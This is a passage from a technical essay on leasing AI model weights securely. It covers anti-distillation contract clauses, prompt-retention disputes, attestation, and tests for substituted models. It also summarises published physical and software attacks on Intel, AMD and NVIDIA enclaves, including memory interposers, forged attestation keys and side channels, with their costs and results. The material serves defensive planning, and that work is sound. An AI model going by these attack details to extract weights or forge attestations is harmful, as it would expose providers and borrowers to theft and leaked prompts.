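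A contract claim is more promising against a known borrower than against a network of accounts under false names, because the provider at least knows whom to sue. But Anthropic's two reports describe banned accounts and shared intelligence, and give no example of a distiller paying damages. The provider must also show that the borrower trained on the model's answers, and the enclave's records show only that the borrower received them.

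Monitoring the borrower's other machines might help. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a GPU's power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory to tell whether the GPU is training a model, without access to the data. A borrower that controls the machine might falsify those readings, so the paper recommends also measuring power at the rack and the building. Even accurate readings would not distinguish distillation from permitted training, and they would miss any training on machines the borrower kept out of the lease. They would be most useful where the borrower has agreed not to train any models.

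### Rewriting a vague clause

A typical clause might say: "The Borrower shall not use the Model's answers to develop a competing model." The enclave can't detect a breach of this, because the development happens somewhere else. It can measure the volume of answers, their level of detail and their resemblance to known distillation. A better clause would use those measurements:

1. The approved program shall release at most 40 million output tokens in any 24 hours, and shall not release full reasoning or word probabilities.
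2. The program shall score every request with the distillation filter identified by hash in Schedule A, and shall report to the Provider only the weekly numbers of requests and flagged requests.
3. If the filter flags more than 0.2% of requests in any week, the daily allowance falls to 10 million tokens until the named auditor has examined the flagged requests on the Borrower's premises.
4. Training a competing model on the answers remains a breach, whether or not the filter detects it. The Borrower shall let the auditor test any language model that it releases during the lease or within one year afterwards.

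At 30 million tokens a day and 500 tokens an answer, the borrower makes 420,000 requests a week. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 420 flags, half the limit of 840. If the borrower added distillation requests disguised so well that the filter caught only one in 20, it could add about 8,750 a week before passing the limit, and would need 46 weeks instead of 20 days to collect 400,000 answers. If the filter caught fewer than one in 500, the borrower would never pass the limit, and the provider would have to rely on the cap and the fourth paragraph.

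Before signing, the two sides should test the 0.2% limit by running the filter on the bank's real work for a month, then set the limit from the result. Anthropic's false-alarm rate comes from its own mix of customers, and a bank that sends the same fraud-checking instructions thousands of times a day may look very much like a distiller. The bank should also negotiate a higher cap for emergencies, since the original clause would have let it use as many tokens as it needed on the day of a major fraud.

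## How does the borrower know it is getting what was agreed?

The bank also wants its terms enforced: its prompts must stay private, and the model must be the one it chose. It usually has only the provider's promise on both. Two disputes in 2026 showed the limits of such promises. In June, Anthropic openly withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models. In November, security researchers found prompts leaking from several other companies, including prompts those companies were not supposed to store.

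### The disputes over stored prompts

Anthropic changed its data retention rules with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Covered Models*, its policy page for these models, required prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days, with automated review. The rule also covered customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that using the new models voided an existing zero-retention agreement for that traffic. Customers could not opt out, so they could keep zero retention only by staying with older models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's Bedrock service enforced the rule by blocking requests to Fable 5 unless the customer had agreed to share data with the provider.

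Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reasons for storing prompts. An attacker can divide a harmful project into many tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts, sometimes using logins stolen from honest customers. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic adds that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. The argument about misuse is good, since distillation campaigns work this way. But a month of stored prompts is also worth stealing, and some customers have legal duties about who may hold their data.

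By September, large customers were limiting their use of Anthropic's models, as The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported. Kerner writes that Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models and that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, wanted an irrevocable promise of zero retention before offering Fable to its own customers, according to an article on Wallstreetcn. An irrevocable promise mattered because these customers had just learned that an ordinary one might not extend to the next model.

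Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these logs for serious misuse and stolen logins, then send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. In late November, Anthropic was still introducing the system in phases. Meanwhile, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, under an arrangement that Anthropic "may modify or withdraw".

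This gives the customer control over the stored copy, but the model and the detection software still have to read the text, and the customer has only Anthropic's word that neither keeps another copy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach from OpenAI, a system that looks for misuse across related exchanges and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, much like the counting filters described earlier. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. A lease that promises zero retention should list its exceptions.

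The November case was about promises that companies had not withdrawn. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty AWS account. If anyone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it had come from. Dragos's own account, HD Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), lists three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-retention settings.

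None of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos contacted it. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys in them within hours. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches carried a zero-retention flag, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Those providers may have deleted everything they processed, but deletion could not stop an attacker from copying a prompt on arrival.

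Other leaks involved no attacker. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and opened some of them. It has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and says it found no sign that the prompts themselves reached outsiders.

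OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies that run models, responded to the findings on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model) from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's zero-retention setting had sent requests to endpoints with a zero-retention policy, so it relied on providers' promises. The company now wants validation before it restores an endpoint, and plans to run tests like Dragos's continually.

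Any borrower can copy the planted-key test with little effort, but it catches only someone who tries to use the keys. A provider that quietly stored every prompt and never used the keys would pass.

### Checking the enclave before sending a prompt

Attestation can help with the problem Dragos found by letting the borrower check the software before sending the provider a prompt. This works like key release with the roles reversed, so the borrower does the checking and withholds a prompt instead of a key. Attestation would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic announced its change and customers disliked the change itself.

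The enclave adds *h*, the hash of the weights, to its signed evidence. The borrower's software makes the same checks that a key broker would, then compares *h* with the hash in the lease. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it, and includes a key for encrypting the answer. Otherwise it sends nothing. The serving program calculates *h* as it loads the weights, so the borrower can trust *h* only if it has already approved the program.

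A company that receives a prompt with a zero-retention flag can ignore the flag and keep the text. Encrypting the prompt so that only the approved enclave can read it prevents this, and also protects the prompt from resellers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a reseller passing on an encrypted prompt that it can't open.

If the provider later adds logging to the serving program, the measurement changes and the borrower's software stops sending prompts. The provider can still require the new version and retire the old one, as Anthropic might have done in June, but it can't make the change secretly.

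A borrower that runs the machines itself can also monitor the data they send out. It should insist that usage records and renewal requests be signed but unencrypted, so it can read them. A dishonest program could still hide text in numbers that are supposed to be random. With 64 such bytes in each hourly renewal, it could leak about 1.5 kilobytes a day, or roughly 250 words. That would be enough to reveal a password or the name of a takeover target, but far too little to copy the borrower's documents.

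Cohere began selling this kind of protection on 16 September 2026. Its Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models, and the new version runs them in an enclave that covers an Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs, at no extra charge. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's serving work, told Kerner that nobody can see customer data, "including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator". Every answer comes with an attestation report. Cohere has also registered the expected measurements with Intel, whose attestation service can confirm that a machine matches them at startup.

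Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens only at start-up or for each request. An attestation that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect that prompt. One attestation is enough if the borrower checks it before sending the first prompt and uses the key in it to encrypt everything sent afterwards. A restarted enclave would have a new key, so the borrower would have to check a new attestation.

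### Finding out what the approved program does

Intel's service can confirm that Model Vault is running the software Cohere approved, but not whether that software stores prompts. Cohere plans to publish the full serving code so that independent auditors can look for logging, exports and leaks. Until then, a customer can verify the software's measurement without knowing much about what the software does. Even with the source code, the customer would need a reproducible build to confirm that the measured software was built from that code.

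A public log of approved versions would make it hard for a provider to give one customer different software in secret. Suppose a provider publishes a clean program for everyone to inspect, then sends one bank a "routine update" that copies the bank's prompts. If the bank's software accepts only measurements that appear in a public log, the provider has to publish the altered version's measurement where other customers and researchers can see it. They would ask for the source, and the provider would have to refuse or expose the change. Log entries must be permanent, and several parties should compare their copies so that the provider can't show the bank a different log. Miller adds that such logs keep a history of attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later work out what ran on a given day. After a leak, the bank could learn which weeks of prompts were at risk.

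Published code can still have flaws that attackers can exploit. In November, attackers used a flaw in SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, to run their own code on a server at NEAR AI, which sells private inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that they could have watched requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Phala, which like NEAR AI uses enclaves to keep operators out, had a similar incident. An attacker got in through the software there too, and *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the attacker could read requests although the hardware worked as designed.

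Kang is trying to replace some of this inspection with mathematical proof. His system Bastion proves that a compiled program for running Llama 2 can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. The proof covers any weights that fit the 7-billion-weight version. His other system, Verity, also proves that each answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, but for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The largest commercial models are more than a thousand times that size and run on far more complicated software, so a borrower can't yet demand such a proof for them. The borrower might instead ask for a proof covering the small part of the program that handles files and network connections.

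Providers have reasons to keep their serving code secret. The code may contain details of the model's design, cost-saving methods that competitors could copy, and misuse filters that a hostile reader could learn to evade.

As a compromise, an outside auditor can read the source under a confidentiality agreement, build it, and sign a statement naming the resulting measurement and the properties checked, such as "writes no prompt to disk". The borrower's software then accepts only measurements with that signature. This works best if the borrower helps choose the auditor, because a firm that depends on the provider for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also has to review every update, which may tempt both sides to accept a quick look at the changes.

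The provider can reduce the auditor's work by dividing the program into two parts. A small public part would decrypt prompts, control the disk and network, and encrypt answers. The secret part would run the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated area with no access to the disk or network. The borrower could then read the public part without relying on the auditor. The secret part could still store one user's prompt and leak it to another, so a service with many customers would have to clear that part's memory between customers. This risk is much smaller in a lease with a single borrower.

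### Catching a cheaper model

A borrower without attestation can test whether the answers have become worse. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that help show how well this works. It compares an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 running normally on a GPU with the same model running on CPUs, with its weights rounded to 4 bits and a different context size. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the normal version scored 58.9% and the rounded one 51.4%. But three runs of the rounded model scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, so chance alone could shift the result by several points.

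The number of questions needed for a reliable test is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the true scores of the agreed model and the service. This gives an 80% chance of catching the difference and a 5% risk of a false accusation. The table applies it to a provider that serves the rounded model for some or all requests.

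| Requests that get the cheaper model | Drop in average score | Questions needed for each side of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5 points | About 690 |
| Half | 3.75 points | About 2,700 |
| One in ten | 0.75 points | About 68,000 |

A careful cheat would therefore substitute the model only part of the time, or round the weights less severely. It could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the agreed model. The 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examined such tactics and found that tests based only on the text of the answers are weak against them. Tests that use the probability of each word work better, because the probabilities show small differences that the text hides. But few services supply these probabilities, and the rewritten lease clause in the previous section forbids releasing them, to make distillation harder. Under that clause, the borrower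 would lose its best statistical test.

The borrower also needs something to compare the answers with. If the model's weights are published, the borrower can run its own copy. For a closed model, it has only earlier answers from the same provider, which may show that the service has changed but can't show that it matched the agreement to begin with.

Attestation replaces this guesswork with a comparison of hashes, provided the checking software is correct. Kang and his colleagues audited six enclave-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Verification sometimes passed for the wrong model. In other cases, nobody checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the attested CPU and GPU had worked on the same request. A provider could exploit this last gap by showing the borrower one protected GPU and running the model on another.

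A matching hash may also be insufficient. A program can load the agreed weights, so that *h* matches, and then round them in memory to save compute, which gives the borrower a less precise model. It can also cut short the model's intermediate reasoning to save tokens. The lease should therefore specify the number format, the reasoning limit and the other settings that affect quality, and the approved program should include them in its attestation.

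### Tying a test result to the model

Even a perfect match shows only that the provider is serving the file named in the lease. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed Attestable Audits to link that file to a test result without showing the weights to the auditor or the test to the provider.

The provider can first have an enclave make a smaller version of the model by rounding its weights. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. To run the test, the auditor and the provider both check a fresh enclave. The auditor then sends it encrypted questions and an encrypted scoring program, and the provider sends it the encrypted model. The scoring program runs in a sandbox and releases a single overall result, *R*. The enclave signs a statement containing *R* and the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring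 program, and publishes it in a public log.

When someone later uses the model, the serving enclave fetches that statement and does not run if its model's hash differs from the one in the statement. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and *R*. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good safety score can show the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

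The prototype was very slow because it ran on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The researchers used three tests of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
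| L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPUs. By their own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU; the 21.7 times they report compares a GPU with a CPU outside the enclave. A test that produced 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. They expected running the method on protected GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times. The measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips suggest it could now be much lower, since those chips lost only a few per cent of their speed on most work. Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection to the method, particularly as the provider needs to run each test only once per version.

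The signed statement proves that the rounded version came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues treat this as grounds for accepting the rounded version's result as an approximation of the original's. But their own scores for the two were more than seven points apart on the knowledge test, so a borrower should ask for the result of the exact version it will use. Everybody also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Running the test on several manufacturers' enclaves would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the model or the questions.

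A bank could act as the auditor before signing a lease. It might load 500 old transactions, half of them fraudulent, into the enclave and have the model scored on them there. The provider would never see the transactions, so it couldn't tune the model to them, and the bank would never see the weights. If the model judged 90% correctly, the bank would know its accuracy on similar cases to within about 2.6 percentage points, and could write the model's hash into the lease. When the provider offered a new version, the bank could run the same 500 cases again before accepting it.

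## Does the guarantee hold when the borrower owns the building?

A test result signed by an enclave is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of the signing key. People with physical access to the chip have little reason to attack it in a cloud company's data centre, but in a leased installation they may be the people the provider is worried about.

Chipmakers designed server enclaves mainly for clouds, where the expected attacker is an intruder, another customer or a dishonest administrator working through software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that the design trusts the running machine's host not to attack it physically. The host and the administrator usually work for the same company, so the design guards against that company's software attacks but relies on it not to tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable for a cloud company with guards, cameras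 and thousands of customers to lose, but a borrower that keeps the server in its own building can work on the hardware unobserved for as long as it likes.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar limit. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), their protection is meant to withstand someone intercepting data on its way to the GPU, but not sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

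The processor's main memory is easier to reach, because it sits on separate modules that plug into the server. Intel's early enclaves, for personal computers, protected up to 512 megabytes of it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, explain that Intel weakened the encryption to raise that limit to a terabyte. On current servers, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is current or an old copy. Researchers have exploited both weaknesses.

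### Cheap attacks on the memory

Four published attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the newer one.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
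| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations |

Researchers at the universities of Leuven and Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says an attacker with limited physical access can carry it out without leaving a trace. Intel and AMD had responded to the same team's earlier attack with software fixes in 2024, but Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still exposed.

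The WireTap attack targeted the attestation key itself. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment came from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says the attack extracted the key within 45 minutes.

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended this to the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine, so a broker that required the latest patches would have accepted it. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work without any enclave protection.

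That result matters a great deal for a lease, because the weights are in the GPU most of the time. None of the four attacks reads a GPU's memory directly. But an enclave on the CPU usually configures the GPU and handles the weights first, so a borrower who can fake the CPU enclave doesn't need to break the GPU's security.

DDRop is cheaper and easier to hide. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that someone can install in minutes and that runs at the memory's normal speed. The attacker needs only one brief visit to the machine and does everything else through software. The researchers could read another enclave's memory only in TDX's default mode, but even in TDX's stronger mode they could forge the measurement of a machine they controlled, so a program with a back door could pass as the approved one. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP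 Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team is publishing the board's designs and the attack code.

Intel and AMD knew about each attack before it was published. Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside what its memory encryption was meant to stop, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws, but said that an optional mode on newer chips offers some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position for DDR5. AMD also took this position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its notice on physical attacks like Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail. It planned no mitigations for either.

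The chipmakers have been open about this limit, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking a promise. But the provider can't expect a repair. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. AMD made one exception in December 2025, when it began releasing fixes for a different physical attack, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

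The low prices weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a borrower with $50 million to gain faced $40 million in expected damages, and an enclave that cost $20 million to break was enough to deter it. If an attack instead costs only $200,000, nearly all of it for a skilled engineer's time, copying the model is profitable. To deter the borrower, the provider would have to add almost $10 million to the cost of the attack or raise the chance of proving the theft from 20% to 25%.

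Most banks would never try this, whatever the price. The calculation is about the borrower who would.

### Attacks that need no tools

A borrower that runs its own machines also controls the software around the enclave, and some recent attacks require only that control. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers *SKYFALL*, which recovers data from AMD enclaves through traces left inside the processor. AMD gave Skyfall an entry in a catalogue of security flaws.

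These attacks are closer to what the chipmakers promise to prevent, so a provider can more reasonably expect patches and can refuse to release the key to a machine without them. But patches don't always restore trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys. The chip uses a different key for each firmware version, but anyone who has the secret can work out the later keys too, so an attestation that shows the latest firmware proves very little.

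Intel's enclaves also leak through *side channels*, indirect signals such as timing that reveal what a program is doing. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed users' prompts from protected machines without decrypting any memory. The prompts leak while the CPU converts text into tokens, so protecting the GPU doesn't help. Intel excludes this kind of side channel from its threat model as well.

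A borrower that runs the machines in its own building already knows its prompts, so TDXRay mainly threatens borrowers when the provider or a third company runs the machines. In that case, it weakens the assurance a borrower gets from checking an enclave before sending it anything. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the conversion step for the full vocabulary of Llama 3.2 so that its memory use no longer depends on the text, and found the overhead acceptable. A borrower should ask whether the approved program includes such a change.

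### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen model

If a borrower copies a model's weights, the copy will lose much of its commercial value when the provider releases a better model, and the borrower would have to steal again to keep up.

A borrower with an attestation key can imitate an enclave. Chuang and colleagues used theirs to sign any report they liked, with no enclave running. In a lease, the borrower could start an ordinary program, sign a statement that it is the approved one, and receive the key that decrypts the weights. The borrower could do the same for every later model the provider sends to that machine.

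The other controls would fail as well. A false enclave could ignore the token limit and the expiry date, skip the misuse filter, and sign a usage record with whatever total the borrower chose. The provider would see no violations and would bill the borrower for less than it had used.

The key broker cannot detect the false enclave, because the signature is mathematically correct. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE, whose release format depends on these signatures, cites the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The false enclave will keep passing until the chip's manufacturer revokes the certificate, and the manufacturer needs a reason to do so. A provider might catch a careless thief by looking for the same chip in two places at once, but a careful thief would switch off the real enclave and run only the false one.

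A stolen key can also hurt people outside the lease. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. This is because attestation identifies the software but not the particular server. A bank could therefore check an attestation correctly and still send its prompts to a compromised machine elsewhere.

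Accepting only the chips listed in the lease makes a key stolen elsewhere useless, but the borrower has the listed chips.

### Making the attack harder

The provider could try to keep the borrower away from the hardware by locking the machines in a cage, sealing the servers and putting cameras on them. This adds little to the cost of an attack, since bribing a technician costs far less than $10 million, but it could raise the chance of proving that an attack took place. In the example, an increase of five percentage points is enough, and a broken seal or a gap in the video might provide it. The seals would have to stay in place for the whole lease, because DDRop needs only one short visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that someone could plant the board while the server is in transit, so the provider should inspect the machine before sealing it.

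A locked cage around the servers is weak protection against a government. Its police can order a guard to open the cage, and its courts may not treat the broken seal as a breach of contract.

Having a third company run the machines is a stronger barrier, and it fits what the chipmakers assume. To open a server, the borrower would have to corrupt the operator's staff or get past them. A large cloud company would lose far more by being caught helping than one customer could pay it. An individual technician might accept a smaller bribe, so two people should be present whenever anyone opens a server. Because the protection depends on who controls physical access, an arrangement like AWS AI Factories, where only AWS staff may operate the machines, protects the weights from the borrower only if the borrower can't enter the room alone.

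Another approach is to prove where the machine is, or who holds it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about showing that an enclave runs in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it holds. Intel says platform owners can already use certificates to identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have been adopting location checks or lists of approved processors since TEE.fail.

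Requiring proof of a machine's location makes an attack harder for an outsider, who can no longer buy a second-hand server and attack it at home. It does nothing against a borrower that holds an approved machine, because the proof would correctly show the machine in the borrower's building. Signal timing is also weak because a quick signed reply shows only that someone with the key is nearby, so a borrower that has extracted the key can reply from any computer in the room.

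A tamper-responding enclosure would erase the keys if somebody opened it. Banks already keep valuable keys in small sealed devices that work this way. Such a device could guard the key to the weights until the key is released, but once the model is running, the enclosure has to surround the whole server. A machine with eight large GPUs can give off more than ten kilowatts of heat, so cooling has to pass through the walls. Memory modules also fail, and every repair would erase the keys and require somebody to come and set the server up again. A false alarm would also erase the keys, which would stop the bank's fraud checks.

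Such an enclosure could still be the best option for a machine the borrower runs itself. A failed attack would destroy what the thief wanted and leave evidence, so attacks would cost more and be more likely to be proven. The cost of defeating an enclosure built around an AI server is unknown. Chipmakers are working on smaller versions of the idea. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into the back of its Versal Gen 2 chips. But Versal is a line of reprogrammable chips, and a large model would normally run on GPUs alongside a server processor.

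Alternatively, the borrower's machines could run most of the model's layers and send intermediate results to the provider, which would keep and run the rest. Even a borrower that read every byte in its building would then have an incomplete model. It would have to train a replacement for the missing layers, and it could use the results exchanged with the provider as training data. That might cost millions of dollars, but probably much less than building the whole model.

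This protection would slow the model and reduce the borrower's privacy. The model produces one token at a time, so a 500-token answer could need 500 trips to the provider, adding ten seconds at 20 milliseconds per trip. The provider would receive intermediate results that can reveal the prompts, and the model would stop whenever the connection failed. Dividing the model among machines all in the borrower's building avoids these problems but adds very little protection, since the thief can use the same cheap equipment on each one.

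The remaining option is to lease only models whose theft the provider could tolerate. This reduces the borrower's gain from theft instead of raising the cost of theft. If expected damages are $40 million, a model worth $30 million to the borrower is safe even if the enclave adds no protection. The provider may be able to lease an older model on this basis but not its newest one.

Protection for a model that could help someone build a weapon should depend on the harm its theft could cause, not on its commercial value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for models whose theft would be dangerous, RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves that are protected against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current server enclaves don't offer this protection. A provider that follows RAND should therefore keep such a model out of the borrower's building, however good the contract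 is.

### Signatures that grow old

Even an enclave that nobody can open relies on cryptography that may be broken while the machine is still in use. AMD's attestation uses the ECDSA P-384 signature scheme, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. A large enough quantum computer or an unexpected mathematical discovery could break schemes of this type. A thief who could work out private keys from public ones could then imitate every chip that relies on the scheme, or the manufacturer that certifies those chips. Locked rooms and sealed boxes would not help, because the thief would not need to visit the machine.

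Newer *post-quantum* schemes are designed to resist quantum computers, and a provider that signs a lease for several years should plan to switch to one. Switching is harder in a chip than in a web browser because the chip's attestation key and certificates come from the factory. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to TDX but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Intel (2026) says it was the first processor maker to put post-quantum-ready cryptography in its platforms. A particular server may still be unable to sign its attestations with a post-quantum scheme, so the provider should ask whether it can.

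For a machine that can't, the provider could have the enclave create a post-quantum key at installation and register it with the key broker while the old signature is still trustworthy. Later checks would require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The enclave would need to keep the new key through restarts, and the parties would have to repeat the registration whenever they replaced a chip.

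The message that delivers the key to the weights needs post-quantum protection sooner than the chip's signature does. The signature has to withstand attack only until the broker has checked it, but a borrower can record the encrypted message today and, if someone breaks the encryption years later, recover the key and decrypt the weights already on its disk. Switching that message to post-quantum encryption requires software changes on both sides, and a provider can insist on it even where the chip's signature can't be replaced.

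## Can cryptography do this without trusted hardware?

An enclave has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so a borrower who breaks into the chip can read them. Cryptographic methods can compute on numbers that stay encrypted, or that are split so that no single party holds them. With these methods, a borrower could take the server apart and still not be able to read the weights, and neither side would have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. But the methods are slow, and most of them need the provider to take part in computing every answer.

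### Computing on encrypted weights

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Enc(*a*) and Enc(*b*) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, there are operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

Inference consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a computer can run a whole model on encrypted data. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes how a provider could use this to lease a model. The provider encrypts every weight with a public key and gives the encrypted weights to the borrower. The borrower encrypts its prompt with the same key, runs the model on its own machines and gets an encrypted answer. Only the provider has the private key, so the borrower must send the answer back for decryption. The provider can count these requests and refuse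 them when the lease ends.

In the simplest version, the borrower asks for a decryption after every token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 requests to the provider.

The provider can also read the answers. The borrower can prevent this by adding a random number to the encrypted answer before sending it and subtracting the same number afterwards. But then the provider can't tell what it is decrypting, and a dishonest borrower could send it the encrypted weights. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under homomorphic encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into each encrypted block. If the provider had packed 8 billion weights as tightly, the borrower could recover them all in about 244,000 decryptions, as many as it would need to read fewer than 500 answers. To stop this, the borrower would have to prove that each block came from running the model, which would take more computation.

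Even the basic computation is very slow under encryption. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their open-source system, Themis, by running a 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights on one H100 GPU. One pass through all the layers, which is the work needed to choose one token, took 366.4 seconds. Without encryption, the same pass probably takes about a hundredth of a second, so the slowdown is roughly 37,000 times, within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 given by Cheng and colleagues.

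A lease would be even slower, because the weights would need to be encrypted too. Fan and colleagues encrypted the prompt but not the weights, to protect a customer from the company running the model, so most of their multiplications involved only one encrypted number. With encrypted weights, nearly all would involve two, and each of those needs an extra step afterwards.

The methods are improving quickly. An earlier technique took 1,651.9 seconds on the same test, 4.5 times as long. Four more improvements of that size would bring the pass below one second. *TurboFHE* (2026) also automates splitting the work across several GPUs. But the models a provider would most want to protect are more than a hundred times larger than the 8-billion-weight model used in the test.

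### Dividing the model between two parties

In *multi-party computation*, each side holds part of every number. To share a weight of 7, for example, the provider might keep 52 and give the borrower −45. Real systems draw these shares at random from a fixed range, so neither share reveals anything by itself. The two sides split the prompt the same way and combine their shares of the answer at the end.

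Adding two shared numbers is easy, because each side adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. If the provider holds *w*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the borrower holds *w*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the product they want is

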